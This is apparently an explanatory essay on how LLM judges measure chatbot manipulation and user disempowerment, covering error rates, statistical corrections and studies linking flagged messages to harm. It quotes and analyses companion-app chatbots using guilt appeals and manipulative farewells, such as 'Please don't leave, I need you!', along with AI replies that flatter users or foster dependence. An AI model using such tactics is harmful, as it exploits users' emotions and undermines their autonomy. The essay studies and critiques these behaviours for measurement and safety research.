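| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% | 720 |
| Actualised action distortion | 0.018% | 270 |

Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

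People who repeat such figures can easily leave out that they measure potential. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports the first figure as "signs of reality distortion" in 1 in 1,300 chats. But Opus was rating what a conversation could do, so most of the chats counted may not have distorted anyone's beliefs.

### What "within one level" can hide

To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 English conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare. Opus's ratings matched the person's exactly in 74.3% of cases and were within one level in 96.3%. The main text reports only the second figure, as "over 95%".

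Many of the study's results depend on whether a conversation is at least moderate, and a one-level error between mild and moderate changes whether it counts. Sharma and colleagues don't say how the errors were spread across the levels. This invented table shows one possible spread that fits both published percentages.

| Person's label | Opus: none | Opus: mild | Opus: moderate | Opus: severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
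| None | 170 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Mild | 8 | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| Moderate | 3 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Severe | 0 | 2 | 4 | 35 |

Here the person rated 94 items moderate or severe, and Opus flagged 69 of them (73%). Opus also flagged another 38 that the person had rated lower, so only 69 of its 107 flags (64%) matched the person's rating. A program that rated every item mild would flag nothing, yet it would be within one level of the person's rating on 309 of the 350 items (88%).

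The real table could be much better than this, because the published figures allow an accuracy at the moderate threshold of anywhere from 74% to 96%. Any error of two or more levels must cross the line between mild and moderate, so at least 13 of the 350 ratings were on the wrong side of it. If all the one-level errors also crossed it, 90 ratings were on the wrong side.

The researchers tested each scale on only 50 conversations, so an exact match rate of 75% has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. The conversations came from users who had pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the researchers included extra cases that earlier classifiers had rated severe. This was sensible because 50 random conversations would probably have contained no severe cases, but it means the test provides little evidence of how often Opus raises false alarms in ordinary traffic.

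A larger test of the screening model used 5,000 conversations. The model screened out 11.7% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion. This loss is small and would make the published rates slightly too low, but the test compared two models and doesn't show how human readers would have rated the conversations.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector screens a million conversations, of which 0.1% are manipulative. Its sensitivity (another name for recall) is 90%, so it flags 900 of the 1,000 manipulative conversations. Its specificity, the share of harmless conversations it correctly passes, is 99%, so it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, or 9,990. Only about 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct.

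The table shows the same detector at different levels of prevalence, which means the true share of conversations that are manipulative.

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 1% |

The number of false flags barely changes from row to row because nearly all the conversations in each are harmless. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which studies the same problem on content platforms, finds that the false-positive rate is the main source of error for rare violations. At a prevalence of 0.1%, cutting the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 50% would reduce flags by only 400, but cutting its specificity from 99% to 98% would nearly double them. The detector would need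 a specificity of about 99.9% for half its flags to be correct.

Screening reduces the number of false positives. If Opus had a specificity of 99% for severe reality distortion and had rated all 1.5 million conversations, it would have wrongly flagged about 15,000. Because it rated only the 110,233 that passed the screen, the same error rate would produce about 1,100. That is almost exactly the number it flagged, so a 1% error rate among the screened conversations could account for the entire 0.076%. Even if Opus had made no such errors in the 50 test conversations, its true error rate could still be as high as 6%.

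Opus may well have done much better than that. Many of the conversations it misclassified would also be ones a person would call moderate, so they aren't necessarily harmless. But the validation sample is too small to rule out a true rate of severe cases several times lower than the published one.

The study's own summaries show that some flags were wrong. Among 539 conversations flagged because users treated Claude as an authority over them, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users demanding that Claude call *them* "Master" or act as their servant. In another group of conversations, rated moderate for user vulnerability, people were writing fiction about characters in crisis. Sharma and colleagues warn that their rates aren't precise estimates.

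### Are the actualised rates a lower bound?

Sharma and colleagues say their figures for actualised disempowerment are likely to be lower bounds. They can only count people who reveal what happened in the same conversation, and someone who acts on Claude's advice and regrets it may never come back to say so. Someone who has adopted a false belief usually won't know it is false. The researchers also told Opus to answer "unknown" unless the user had explicitly described a changed belief or a regretted action.

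These are good reasons to think that Opus missed many cases, but they don't make the figures lower bounds. The figures are too low only if the missed cases outnumber the false flags. Suppose that 150 of the roughly 720 conversations flagged for actualised reality distortion were real cases, and that Opus missed another 350. There would then be 500 real cases, so the published rate would be too high even though Opus missed most of them.

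It wouldn't take many errors to produce these totals. The researchers grouped about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, so wrongly flagging a tenth of them would produce all 720 flags. For action distortion, wrongly flagging about 2% of 13,172 conversations would produce all 270. False flags seem especially likely for reality distortion, because Opus had to decide that the user's new belief was false. If a woman says that Claude has convinced her that her husband is hiding money, for example, the transcript may not show whether he is.

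The team tested these classifiers much less thoroughly than the severity ratings, refining the instructions until the results matched their own judgement on a handful of examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections across the larger dataset. Opus flagged at most about 0.05% of all conversations, so the false-positive rate is indeed low and can't be higher than that, but at that rate every flag would be false.

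The published confidence interval for actualised reality distortion, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for sampling error and assumes that every label is correct.

Opus found no actualised distortion of value judgements. The researchers rightly say that this isn't evidence of absence, and they had found no examples to test the classifier on. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an LLM judge that missed about four in five failures by customer-transaction agents. It explains that a judge that never flags anything will return zero whatever the true rate is, so only human labels can put a limit on that rate.

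### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have long had the same difficulty with imperfect medical tests. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to work backwards from the share of people who test positive to the share who have the disease. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the method for LLM judges. The share of conversations that a detector flags is the sum of its correct and false flags:

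flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The detector in the example flagged 1.089% of conversations. With the correct sensitivity (90%) and specificity (99%), the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 0.10%, which is the true prevalence. If the researcher instead assumes a specificity of 99.2%, the estimate more than triples to (0.01089 − 0.008) / 0.892, or about 0.32%. At an assumed specificity of 98.9%, the estimate falls slightly below zero. Sensitivity matters far less here. Assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

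Measuring a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 percentage points would require people to label about 38,000 harmless conversations. Even then, the corrected estimate of how often manipulation occurs could lie anywhere from zero to about 0.2%.

Real calibration sets are much smaller. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The researchers estimated the model's specificity from 94 dissimilar pairs, of which it judged 91 correctly (96.8%), and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. Their confidence intervals account for uncertainty about the judge's errors. But with a false-positive rate of 3.2%, the correction can't give a usable estimate when the judge calls fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, so the researchers set such estimates to zero.

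Setting negative estimates to zero can bias the results upward, because it removes the errors on the low side and keeps those on the high side. In the simulations in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), the method was generally unbiased but overestimated prevalence when the disease was rare and the specificity was 95% or less, mostly for this reason. When the prevalence was 1% and the specificity 99%, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time.

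### Vulnerable users and approving ones

Valid ratings of potential disempowerment should correlate with other variables as the theory predicts. Sharma and colleagues expected the ratings to be higher among vulnerable users, and they mostly rose with each level of vulnerability. The researchers take this as support for treating vulnerability as a sign of elevated risk.

However, Opus rated both from the same transcript, so a general impression that a conversation was troubling could have raised both ratings. The written criteria also overlap. Under them, Opus should rate uncritical agreement more severely when the stakes are high, and mental-health crises count as high stakes. Suppose two users say that a colleague is ignoring them on purpose, and Claude agrees with both in the same words. If only one user is in a crisis, Opus should rate that user's conversation more severely. Considering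 a user's circumstances is reasonable when rating risk, but it guarantees some correlation with vulnerability.

A stronger test would measure vulnerability separately, for example by having users fill in a questionnaire. Another would use a different model to rate Claude's replies, without showing it anything the user disclosed about their state of mind. If the association still appeared, shared impressions and overlapping criteria would be much less likely to explain it.

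The approval ratings came from users rather than the judge. For all three kinds of distortion, rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The researchers suggest that users may sometimes prefer such conversations, at least in the short term.

This result is weak evidence that the ratings are valid, because almost any theory could explain it. People like to hear that they are right, so we would expect users to rate flattery highly. But a judge that mistook clear, confident advice for disempowerment would also flag conversations that users had good reason to like.

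Timing also complicates the comparison between flagged conversations and the overall average. The share of thumbs-up ratings across all conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and flags became more common over roughly the same period. If flags were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, and users rated flagged conversations exactly as they rated others in the same month, flagged conversations would still score about 0.9 percentage points above the overall average of 79.8%. The researchers found the pattern across different subjects but don't report a comparison within months.

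*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes the finding as users rating such conversations more highly than "a baseline helpful assistant". The baseline was actually the average for all rated conversations with Claude, not a separate assistant, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less disempowering reply.

Conversations that Opus flagged for actualised action distortion got much lower ratings than average. This is limited evidence that the flag detects manipulation, because Opus applied it only when users expressed regret or resentment, and such users tend to press thumbs down.

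### Comparing models, languages and dates

Errors that would make an estimate of prevalence useless can have much less effect on a comparison. Suppose the detector flags 1.089% of conversations in January and 1.534% in June, with the same error rates in both months. Correcting for those errors gives a rise of about half a percentage point whether the detector's specificity is 99% or 99.2%. Ratios are less robust. At 99% specificity, the corrected estimates imply that manipulation has become six times as common (0.10% to 0.60%), but at 99.2% they imply about two and a half times (0.32% to 0.82%).

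This depends on the error rates being equal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this a judge-invariance assumption when researchers measure a judge's errors on one model's outputs and reuse them for another's. The assumption can easily fail. If 0.1% of conversations are manipulative in both English and Portuguese, but the detector's specificity is 99% in English and 98.5% in Portuguese, it will flag 1.09% of English conversations and 1.59% of Portuguese ones. Manipulation would then seem almost 50% more common in Portuguese. Opus's ratings could have this problem, because the validation set included only English conversations.

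Comparisons between chatbots have the same weakness. One chatbot may write in a warmer or more emphatic style that sets off more false alarms. Different chatbots may also attract different people, as Sharma and colleagues point out. They have published their prompts so that other companies can repeat the analysis, but each company would need to check the judge against human labels on its own conversations before comparing rates.

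The study measured change over time using 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers used the same classifier and prompts for every month, so changes in them can't explain the rise.

The new models might have caused some of the increase, but it was spread over several months, whereas a release should produce a sudden jump. More of the conversations were about risky subjects such as mental health and relationships, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. The classifier's errors may also have changed, even though its instructions didn't. For example, if conversations got longer, Opus would have had more chances to flag something in each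 one.

The mix of people who give feedback may also have changed. In a hypothetical month with 10,000 rated conversations, 240 are flagged and 2,000 are complaints about broken code. If a better model cuts those complaints to 500 and nothing else changes, the flagged share rises from 2.4% to 2.8%. The feedback data do differ from ordinary traffic, since the screening model passed 21.6% of the rated conversations in its test but only 7.35% of the random ones. A rise among rated conversations therefore needn't mean a rise among all conversations, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise they observed to any single cause.

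### Combining machine labels with a human-labelled sample

A researcher can avoid estimating sensitivity and specificity by having people label a random sample of the same conversations. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a small human-labelled sample with a large number of machine labels. The simplest version is:

estimate = machine rate on all conversations + (human rate − machine rate on the sample)

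Suppose people read 10,000 of the million conversations and find that 10 are manipulative (0.10%). The detector flags 109 of the same 10,000 (1.09%), so it overestimates the rate by 0.99 percentage points. Subtracting this from the 1.089% it flags across all million conversations gives an estimate of about 0.10%. This method doesn't require any assumption about the detector's accuracy.

But a poor detector can make the estimate less precise. In this example, the margin of error is about 0.20 percentage points, so the interval includes zero. The human labels alone would give a narrower range of about 0.05% to 0.18%. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing how much weight to give the machine labels. Here the best weight would be only about 0.08, and the detector would add as much information as labelling another 800 conversations by hand. Machine labels can be far more useful for common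 properties, but they help very little here because the detector produces so many false flags.

Choosing which conversations people read would be more efficient. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses a model's predictions to guide this choice, and reports that in its experiments this could reduce the number of labels needed by over 80% compared with a classical analysis. In a simple version, people would read 5,000 of the 10,890 flagged conversations and 5,000 of the 989,110 unflagged ones. They would find about 413 manipulative conversations in the first group, which implies about 900 among all the flagged ones, give or take 60. They would probably find one or none in the second group, and if they found none, there could still be up to about 600 among all the unflagged ones. The true number would then be between 840 and 1,550 per million, with most of the remaining uncertainty coming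 from cases the detector missed.

This design would also give Sharma and colleagues the lower bound they want, without requiring them to know how many cases Opus missed. If people checked a random 200 of the 720 conversations flagged for actualised reality distortion and confirmed 150, a reasonable minimum would be about 540 real cases, or 0.036% of conversations.

Besides estimating a rate, researchers often want to study a relationship, such as whether vulnerable users encounter more manipulation. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) presents a method called design-based supervised learning, which uses the human-labelled sample to correct each machine label before the labels go into a regression. It worked well on 18 text-classification tasks, but it requires having the whole collection of texts from the start, and it doesn't show whether any individual label is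 right.

The basic version of these methods assumes that the labelled conversations come from the same population as the rest and that the detector was developed without them (*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, 2025). This rules out conversations that users chose to rate and examples that a team used to refine the detector's prompts. Researchers can label some kinds of conversation more often than others if they know each conversation's chance of selection and weight it accordingly.

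The human labels also have to be right. If annotators wrongly call one in 1,000 harmless conversations manipulative, an estimate that should be 0.1% will come out at about 0.2%. More machine labels won't fix this, because the methods estimate the share of conversations that these annotators would label manipulative. That share could differ a lot between groups of annotators, because people agree poorly on difficult cases.

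For private conversations, the hardest requirement may be getting a random sample that people can read. Sharma and colleagues had models process the 1.5 million conversations so that no person would have to read them, and did their human checks on conversations that users had submitted as feedback. A company could ask randomly chosen users for permission, but those who had confided something painful might well be the most likely to refuse. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude's usage data, using the same privacy-preserving tool. This lets outsiders choose the questions, but if a model assigns the labels, people would still need to check some of them.

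## From a flagged message to a harmed person

Suppose human readers check every flag and confirm that a companion app sent 1,000 manipulative messages last month. We still wouldn't know how many people the app harmed. Some users will have ignored the messages, and others would have acted the same way without them. The app may also have harmed people in conversations that nobody would flag. To estimate harm, we need evidence about what happened to the users, and transcripts contain little of it.

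### Five premises

A user tells her companion chatbot that she is going to bed. It replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The researchers behind *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* took this reply from a real app. If a detector flags it, the conclusion that it harmed her rests on five premises:

1. The message contains the feature that the detector flagged, here a guilt appeal.
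2. In this setting, the guilt appeal is manipulation.
3. She took the message in.
4. She then believed or did something that she otherwise wouldn't have.
5. The change went against her interests.

The detector may be wrong about the feature. One that has learned to associate "sorry" and "missed" with guilt trips might flag "Sorry, I missed your last question." To find out how often this happens, people can label a random sample of messages without seeing the detector's answers.

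A message can also have a flagged feature without being manipulative. Several companion apps let users choose a character, and in one reply from the same research the chatbot grabs the user by the arm and says, "No, you're not going." If the user chose to role-play with a possessive character, this may be the reply he wanted. The character's description, the user's earlier requests and any company instruction to keep users talking would help show whether the reply was manipulative.

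A chatbot's reply to a goodbye may go unread, because the user has already said she is leaving. If she closes the app before the reply appears, it can't have kept her up. The app's records can show whether the reply appeared on her screen, and asking her the next day what she remembers would give some idea of whether she paid attention to it.

Suppose a user reads a flagged message pleading with her to stay, and she stays for another 20 minutes. She might have stayed anyway because she had thought of something else to ask. Nobody can observe what she would have done without the message, so the evidence has to come from comparing similar groups of users, one that got the plea and one that got a plain goodnight.

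Even a real change may not be harmful. If the chatbot had used the same guilt appeal to get her to take her insulin, it would have manipulated her into doing something good for her. Showing that a change went against her interests requires evidence such as lost sleep, lost money, worse health or her own considered judgement, and these can conflict.

Modest doubts about each premise add up quickly. In this invented example, a detector flags 10,000 messages:

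| What is true of the message | Share of the row above | Messages left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It contains the flagged feature | 80% | 8,000 |
| The feature is manipulation in this setting | 75% | 6,000 |
| The person took it in | 80% | 4,800 |
| It changed a belief or action | 10% | 480 |
| The change went against the person's interests | 50% | 240 |

The share of readers who changed a belief or action is probably the hardest figure to guess. A share of 2% would give a total of 48 harmful messages, and 30% would give 720.

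The five premises also leave out some harms. A message can upset someone without changing what they do. After one of the farewell experiments, a participant posted the chatbot's reply on Reddit, and another participant wrote that it was like an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide. The person harmed may also be someone other than the reader. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an AI system that manipulates someone into violence against another person.

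### When the attempt fails

Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself can reply that most of these premises are irrelevant. On this view, the chatbot was wrong to try to bypass the user's reasons for going to bed, even if she went straight to sleep. Similarly, a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket has still done something wrong.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which is damage to a person's autonomy or "cognitive integrity", from outcome harm. In their account, manipulation involves process harm and rational persuasion generally doesn't, but either can lead to outcome harm. For example, a chatbot might use good evidence to persuade someone to eat more healthily, who then develops an eating disorder. On this view, a valid manipulation detector already measures one kind of harm, even without evidence of outcomes such as lost money or sleep.

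This reply is largely right. If a company's chatbot pleads with users every time they say goodbye, the company can't excuse itself by showing that the pleading didn't keep anyone up late. Critics can say that it treats its users badly without a controlled study showing harm.

But the reply holds only if the detector is valid. Some guilt appeals are fair, so detecting one accurately does not by itself show that anyone was wronged.

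Process harm also requires a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* coded 37.4% of five apps' farewells as manipulative, but a language model played the user in every conversation. The farewells are good evidence of how the apps behave, though no person received them. In three other sets of conversations, users said goodbye about 12% to 23% of the time. If the apps treated real users the same way, a manipulative farewell would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations, and some users would leave before reading it. The attempt might still be wrong, but it is hard to see how it could damage the autonomy of someone who never saw it.

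The classifier's output also doesn't measure how serious the harm is. One clingy goodbye and a six-month effort to turn a user against her family both involve process harm. A program that counts flagged messages could easily rank an app with many clingy goodbyes as worse than an app that tried to turn a few users against their families. Ranking the apps properly requires a moral argument or evidence about outcomes, which the score doesn't provide.

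### The European legal standard

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the Act's prohibition as excluding manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. An AI system can therefore be manipulative by the Commission's account without breaching this article, though it may breach other laws. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

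Parts of the legal test resemble the five premises. A technique materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, causing them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. The technique must also have at least a plausible causal link to the distortion.

In other ways, the test is easier to meet. The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional, so the ban can cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data. Likely harm is enough, so an authority doesn't need to find a victim. On distortion, the European Commission draws on consumer law, under which authorities only have to show that a practice was likely to affect the average consumer's decision, not that it affected some percentage of consumers. If a system tailors its manipulation to individuals, authorities may instead consider the effect on a specific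 person.

A detector's score could help show that a system uses a manipulative technique. An experiment on similar people could then support the claim that the technique is likely to distort behaviour. Significant harm needs separate evidence. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* suggests that manipulative farewells fit legal definitions of dark patterns, including the AI Act's. That may be right about the technique, but the experiments measured extra time in a chat rather than harm. *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a post on the law blog Privacy World, notes that the Commission treats dark patterns as an example of manipulative or deceptive techniques when they are likely to cause significant harm.

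The guidelines' example of a chatbot that imitates a friend's or relative's voice to run a scam is much clearer, because the victim's loss is the purpose of the scam.

### Clickbait, polarisation and trust

Few studies have tested whether a flagged feature affects outcomes people care about, but at least one has tested clickbait. In *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning*, Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments that randomly assigned people to read either clickbait or traditional headlines. They recruited one group through Facebook ads aimed at people with a strong taste for clickbait and the other through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks.

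The headline experiments found no effect on affective polarisation (how much people dislike the other political side), on how much information people retained, or on trust in the media. These attitudes and learning outcomes aren't harms in themselves, but they are close to what critics of clickbait worry about, and much closer than clicks are. Even if a detector had labelled every headline in these experiments correctly, its labels would not have predicted a change in any of the three outcomes.

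Clickbait could still do harm despite this result. Munger and colleagues suggest that its most important political effect could come from changing which stories people read, or how many, and an experiment that assigns headlines largely prevents this. They also found that older people and non-Democrats had a stronger preference for clickbait, so any effect outside the experiment would differ between groups.

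### Manipulative farewells and extra minutes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* describes a case where a tactic did change behaviour. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from real apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to 10 more minutes.

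In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these manipulative replies or a neutral one. They rated, among other things, whether they would consider giving up the app. The table shows averages from both experiments.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Would consider giving up the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
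| Promises to say one more thing | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat for significantly longer. The reported increase in engagement of up to 14 times refers to the number of messages people sent after Jessie promised to say one more thing. The neutral group sent hardly any, so this amounts to about 3.4 extra messages and 82 extra seconds.

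The outcome here is engagement, and much of it was reluctant. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had answered a manipulative reply. The participant repeated that they were leaving in about 75% of them, and was being polite in 43%. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra engagement but enjoyment didn't, which counts against the defence that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves.

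Still, 82 seconds is a small harm. Repeated every night, it would add up to about eight hours a year, but the researchers tested only one goodbye per person. They leave the question of psychological harm to future work.

The comparison may also exaggerate how much of the effect came from manipulation. The neutral farewell closed the conversation, whereas a reply like "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" practically requires an answer. A better control would invite an answer without pressure, such as "Goodnight! Do you want me to save that recipe?" The researchers also told participants to say goodbye, so the participants hadn't decided to leave themselves. In ordinary use, people might be harder to delay if they have a bus to catch, or easier if they have talked to the same companion for a year.

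This research shows that a tactic on a list can change behaviour. But people coded the tactics by hand, so the research doesn't test whether any detector's score would predict the change.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, came closest to connecting classifier signals with wellbeing. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, they built 25 classifiers for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey". These cues aren't necessarily manipulative, so the study is more useful as a guide to method than as evidence about manipulation.

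The team ran the classifiers on over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. It could compare classifier results with survey answers for about 400 respondents who chatted mostly in English. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have emotional cues in a larger share of their conversations.

This is useful convergent evidence that the classifiers detect something users would recognise. But the survey recorded attitudes, and only from people who chose to respond to a pop-up. People who already thought of ChatGPT as a friend may also have talked to it more emotionally, so the comparison can't show that the cues had any effect.

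The two organisations also ran a randomised trial, assigning people to text, a neutral voice or a deliberately engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and answered questions about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. These are self-reported measures of wellbeing, and a large enough worsening in one of them would reasonably count as harm.

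*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects of the randomly assigned conditions on these wellbeing outcomes, even though the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across conditions. An earlier summary by Phang and colleagues said that voice users did better than text users after controlling for how long people used the chatbot. But the type of chatbot can affect how long people use it, so controlling for time loses some of the protection against confounding that random assignment provides.

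The trial could easily have missed a small effect. Each of the three text and voice groups had about 327 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation but not much less. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 61% didn't complete the study, and they may have included some of the people it affected most. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. For example, time spent with it correlated at −0.217 with the change in how much people socialised, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The chatbot may have replaced some of their time with friends, or something else may have caused both changes. A man whose girlfriend has just left him may well see fewer people and talk to a chatbot more.

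### Low scores and safety

Treating a low manipulation score as evidence that a chatbot is safe is no easier to defend than treating a high score as evidence of harm. The inference to safety assumes that the detector detects most of the tactics on its list, that the list covers the main ways the chatbot influences people, and that any harm would show in the conversations the detector is run on.

Jessie's promise to say one more thing kept people in the chat longest, although it is polite and, on a plain reading, contains none of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted. Readers in the separate experiment rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they were no more inclined to give up the app, warn others about it or think that someone should sue. A company that monitored only detected cues and complaints could therefore miss its most effective tactic for keeping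 people in the chat.

Influence can also do harm without manipulation, as in the eating disorder example. A low manipulation score for that conversation would be correct, even though the conversation harmed the person.

Other harms may take months to develop. Suppose a man has a friendly chat with his companion chatbot every evening and gradually stops seeing his friends. Each conversation might score close to zero on a manipulation classifier. Phang and colleagues warn that harm from repeated use may not occur within any single conversation and may not be discernible from the conversations at all.

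A few people can also have very high exposure even when the average is low. Among the heavy ChatGPT users whom Phang and colleagues studied, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. If 1,000 people have 20 conversations each and a detector flags 1% of the total, the 200 flags could be spread across 200 people or could cover every conversation that ten people had.

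A low score is still some evidence against harmful influence. Suppose 1% of conversations involve harmful influence, and half of those use tactics on the detector's list. The detector catches 70% of the conversations with listed tactics and flags 1% of all others. If it passes a conversation, the chance of harmful influence falls from 1% to about 0.65%. Even if it caught every listed tactic, the chance would fall only to about 0.5%, so adding the missing tactics to the list would eventually help more than detecting the listed ones better.

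To support a claim of safety, researchers would need to follow up people whose conversations scored low. A study that follows only people whose conversations were flagged can't find the harm that the detector missed.

### Which studies could connect scores to harm

The table ranks four designs by how much they could add to the argument from a flag to a harm.

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness | Ethical limit |
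| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Randomised exposure | Shows whether the messages caused a change | Often short and artificial | Researchers can't knowingly expose people to serious harm |
| 2. Independently verified losses, matched to conversation logs | Shows damage without relying on the person's own opinion | Exposed people may differ from others in many ways | Researchers need access to bank, refund or medical records |
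| 3. Conversation logs linked to later surveys | Can follow many people in ordinary use for months | People choose how much they chat and whether to answer | Researchers link intimate conversations to identifiable people |
| 4. Measured regret | Cheap, and takes the person's own view seriously | People who never notice the manipulation may not regret it | The questions may upset people or make them doubt good decisions |

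Randomised exposure ranks first because the biggest gap in the evidence is usually the lack of a comparison group. Verified losses rank above surveys because a refund record doesn't depend on whether the customer has realised what happened. Regret ranks last because it can miss harm or suggest harm where there was none. Two people who buy the same overpriced insurance after the same misleading chat lose the same amount of money, even if one later sees a cheaper policy and regrets the purchase while the other recommends the insurer to her friends. Another customer might regret buying a good policy simply because he never needed to claim.

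Combining designs would be better than relying on any one. A shopping platform whose assistant invents deadlines could remove them for a random half of its customers, then compare how many in each group ask for a refund. If 2.5% of customers ask for one with the deadlines and 2% without them, the platform would need about 14,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large platform could easily get a sample that size, but it would be very hard for a university.

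Removing a tactic is easier to justify than adding one, because nobody gets worse treatment than before. But if the company has good reason to think the deadlines cost people money, it should remove them for everyone. Consent is also difficult. Phang and colleagues believe that platform users should know about and opt in to any experiment on emotional wellbeing. But the most vulnerable people may be less likely to agree, and a full description of the study would teach participants to spot the tactic. If the risks are small, researchers can describe the aims in general terms and explain the details afterwards.

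Such an experiment would test the tactic but not the detector. To test the detector as well, researchers could write 20 versions of a sales message with detector scores ranging from 0.1 to 0.9 and assign them to customers at random. If the higher-scoring versions led to more refunds, the score would contain some information about harm. If refunds were about the same across versions, the score might still measure manipulation, but there would be no good reason to use it to predict losses.

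### Uses that don't need evidence of harm

Many uses of a score are defensible without these studies, as long as the conclusions are only about the messages. A developer can run two versions of a chatbot through the same test conversations and report that the new one appeals to guilt less often, if the detector makes similar errors on both. An auditor can report that the researchers coded 59% of replies from the companion app PolyBuzz as manipulative, compared with none from Flourish, a wellbeing app. A company that bans its chatbot from pleading with users can use a detector to find possible breaches and have someone check them.

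Other uses depend on premises the score can't support. These include announcing how many people a chatbot harmed, deciding who should get compensation, certifying a product as safe, and finding a breach of Article 5.

The evidence needed to act on a flag also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A company can replace a clingy goodbye that a detector flags with a plain goodnight without knowing whether anyone lost sleep, because users lose almost nothing if the flag was wrong. But if Dana's phone blocked her brother's number because of his score, she might miss a message she needed, so the phone's maker would need much better evidence before allowing that.
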